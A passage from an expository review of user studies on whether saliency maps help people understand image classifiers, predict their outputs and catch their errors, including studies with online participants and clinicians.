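The studies measure whether people like the map, whether they trust the model more, and whether they find more of its errors. These can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without maps, a user accepts 70% of its correct predictions and 70% of its wrong ones. With maps, the user accepts 90% of each. The user trusts the model more and catches only 2 of its 20 errors instead of 6. Yet the user judges 74% of the cases correctly instead of 62%, because most of the predictions are right. Higher overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that people have become better at finding errors.

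### Judging faulty models

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and a map, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether the model was ready to sell.

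The study used a normal model and four faulty cases: a model whose last layer had random weights, a model trained on random labels, the normal model classifying dog breeds absent from its training data, and a model trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles. The maps were plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients.

Participants firmly rejected the first three faulty cases, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They rarely gave the map as their reason. The model that relied on backgrounds is a better test of the maps, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds and its predictions should mostly have been right. These are the average ratings:

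| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, people rated the faulty model much lower than the normal one, and most of them said the map didn't highlight what they expected. This is some evidence that these maps helped. With integrated gradients, people rated the faulty model slightly higher than the normal one.

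However, nobody in the study judged the models without maps, and a beagle in front of a substituted canyon might look suspicious even without a map. Some participants still recommended the faulty model. In the 2022 study of hidden shortcuts, which did include people without maps, SmoothGrad seemed to make people only slightly more cautious.

Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants may have relied on the predicted labels because they could recognise the dogs. It is unclear what participants would do when they can't tell whether a label is right, which is also when they would most need an explanation.

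### Predicting a model's output

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested people's understanding of a model by asking them to predict its output. They recruited 1,150 people online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. Maps appeared only during the study phase, because showing them with the new images could have given away the answers.

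There were three tasks:

- a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass
- a network that separated two families of plants by their leaves, which non-experts find very hard
- a network that often confused two species of fox

Each participant saw one kind of map or none. A control group saw maps from a program that highlighted visually striking areas without using the network. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over the group that saw no map.

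| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Control | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Plain gradient | 66 | 85* | 60 |
| SmoothGrad | 74* | 85* | 56 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 83* | 59 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 80 | 57 |
| GradCAM | 82* | 83 | 54 |
| Occlusion | 75* | 83 | 55 |

The plain gradient was among the best methods for leaves and among the worst for huskies and wolves. Colin and colleagues suggest that speckle explains the difference. A speckled map can still show fine details such as veins, which the leaf network seemed to use, but it breaks a broad patch of snow into scattered dots. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the finding that GradCAM, which produces coarse maps, did best when the network used the background.

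No map helped people with the fox task. A map can show that a network uses the ears, but not whether it responds to their shape, colour or size. Colin and colleagues found that maps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. The study had only three tasks, so other differences between the tasks could also explain this result.

They also scored the maps with a deletion test. Methods that did better on it were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less so. A better deletion score is therefore poor evidence that a map will help its readers.

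### Believing wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people in each. The studies tested GradCAM and three models designed to be easier to interpret, but not plain gradients.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. With GradCAM maps, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones for birds, and 70.8% and 55.2% for ordinary ImageNet photographs. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already believes. Participants who had the maps were poor at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, but the result doesn't show that the maps made them more gullible, because nobody judged the same predictions without maps.

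In another task, participants saw four GradCAM maps of the same bird, one for each of four possible species, with the names hidden. They had to pick the correct species and the one the model had chosen.

| | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the correct species | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Picked the model's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% |

Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. When the model was wrong, people with the maps identified its choice about half the time but did no better than chance at finding the correct species.

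Participants still valued the explanations, even though these did little to help them find errors. On average across all the methods, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, because these ratings vary a lot between people. This criticism applies less to the task of choosing between four species, which has a correct answer.

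*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* collected only ratings. It showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision plain gradient maps from standard and adversarially trained models. The students rated how far they agreed that each map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification. These questions measure liking and trust, so a student could give a map the highest rating on both even when the classification was wrong.

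### Studies with clinicians

Doctors have more at stake than online volunteers and know what to look for. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, most of them trainees, to grade brain tumours from 25 MRI scans (*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, 2024). For each scan, the doctors gave their own grade, then saw the model's prediction, and then saw a SmoothGrad map. They could change their grade after seeing the prediction and again after seeing the map. The researchers had chosen SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it did best on their measure of faithfulness.

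The doctors were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% after seeing the prediction, and 88.5% after seeing the map. The gain from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further gain from the map was not. The model alone was right 88.0% of the time.

The counts of individual decisions show how well the doctors resisted the model's errors:

| | Doctor alone | With prediction | With prediction and map |
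|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the model was wrong (89 decisions) | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| Right when the model was right (670 decisions) | 576 | 612 | 616 |

With the model's prediction, the doctors corrected 36 of their mistakes but made 8 new ones. Adding the map reduced the new mistakes by a net of only one. Overall accuracy rose, but the doctors got worse at catching the model's errors, as in the example at the start of this section.

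The doctors' trust, rated from 0 to 10, averaged 5.3 at first, 6.7 after they saw figures for the model's accuracy, and 6.6 after they had used the predictions and maps. The accuracy figures apparently raised trust, and using the maps didn't raise it further.

The doctors also rated how well each map matched their own judgement. In two of the paper's examples, the map for a correct prediction scored 3.1 out of 10 and the map for a wrong one scored 4.1, so a plausible map was not a reliable sign of a correct prediction. One weakness of the design is that the doctors always saw the map last, after they had committed to a grade twice, and they may have been reluctant to change it again.

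Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians. Only five used maps of plain input gradients, while 20 used GradCAM. Of the 33 studies that directly measured trust, 24 reported an improvement, as did 23 of the 34 that directly measured diagnosis and other decisions. Only six directly tested safety, such as whether clinicians resisted wrong predictions. Two of these found an improvement and two found harm. These counts include other kinds of explanation, such as similar past cases.

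The count for decisions is generous because it includes the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, nearly all of which came from the prediction. Ud Din and colleagues also judged most of the studies to be at high risk of bias, often because they involved fewer than ten clinicians.

The more rigorous studies of heatmaps were less encouraging. In one, 45 emergency physicians used a model with GradCAM maps while reading chest X-rays during their normal work, and did not change their diagnoses. However, another trial, also conducted in clinics, reported better diagnosis across three centres.

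*Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026) compared explanations for software that recognises anatomy during operations. Surgeons gave the saliency map the lowest average satisfaction score. They complained that it marked the obvious boundaries more than the neighbouring areas where an operation is most dangerous.

### Where maps helped

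The gains were clearest in the husky and leaf tasks. In both, people saw several examples before the test and had to learn a rule about the model, whose answers depended on much the same cue in each image. Knowing where the cue was gave them most of the rule. In the husky task, for example, knowing that the model relied on the snow was enough to predict its next answer.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps. The maps helped more often when the task was about the model, such as predicting its output, than when it was about the image, such as naming what it showed. The benefits usually appeared when the model's predictions were wrong in tasks about the model, but when they were right in tasks about the image. Diagnosis is a task about the image, so a user who wants help with one is likely to get the least help when the model is wrong.

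Some studies report gains in diagnosis. In 2026, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reported that GradCAM maps raised the accuracy of three radiologists from 96.7% to 99.9% on 912 images and cut their reading time by about a quarter. But the radiologists always read the scans without maps first, so part of the gain may come from seeing each scan twice. They may also have inferred from a bright spot that the model had found a tumour there, and seeing the model's prediction without a map might have helped as much.

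In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who already had explanations in terms of familiar concepts were right 75% of the time without saliency maps and 81.7% with them. The group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant (p = 0.09).

### The map, the display or the reader

When people do badly with a map, the map may lack the information they need. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this without human readers. They trained two networks on chest X-rays and examined 303,768 decisions from each, at the original hospital and two others. For every map, they measured how concentrated the highlights were in a chosen region of the chest. They then added this score to an error detector based on the model's confidence.

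The score raised the detector's area under the curve (the chance that it ranks a random error above a random correct decision) by at most 0.011. For one network, high concentration was associated with correct decisions at one hospital and with errors at another. A doctor who learned to trust well-placed maps at the first hospital would be misled at the second. Still, the score is only one summary of a map, and a person might notice something the score does not capture.

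Other evidence suggests that some of the problem lies with the people who read the maps. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions with heatmaps. The heatmaps didn't reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions, and errors in a gradient can't explain that result because people had designed the heatmaps by hand. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to the saliency explanations when the model's advice was unsafe. Ophthalmologists in another study often overestimated how well they understood the explanations.

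In a study with 16 clinicians, changing the level of detail and the colours of heatmaps also affected accuracy. But Müller found that the choice of method and the quality of the map had surprisingly little effect across the 68 studies, so a better map may not be enough.

The task can also require information that no sensitivity map contains. A network that mistakes a husky for a wolf because of the husky's face may have large derivatives on the face, and so may a network that correctly recognises a wolf. Even a careful reader with a perfect map could not tell from these derivatives which prediction was wrong.

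Researchers could separate some of these causes by planting a shortcut in the training data and dividing people into three groups. One group would see the gradient map, another would see a hand-drawn outline of the shortcut, and the third would see neither. If only the outline helped people reject the model, the problem would lie in the gradient map or its display. If neither helped, a more accurate map would probably not help either.
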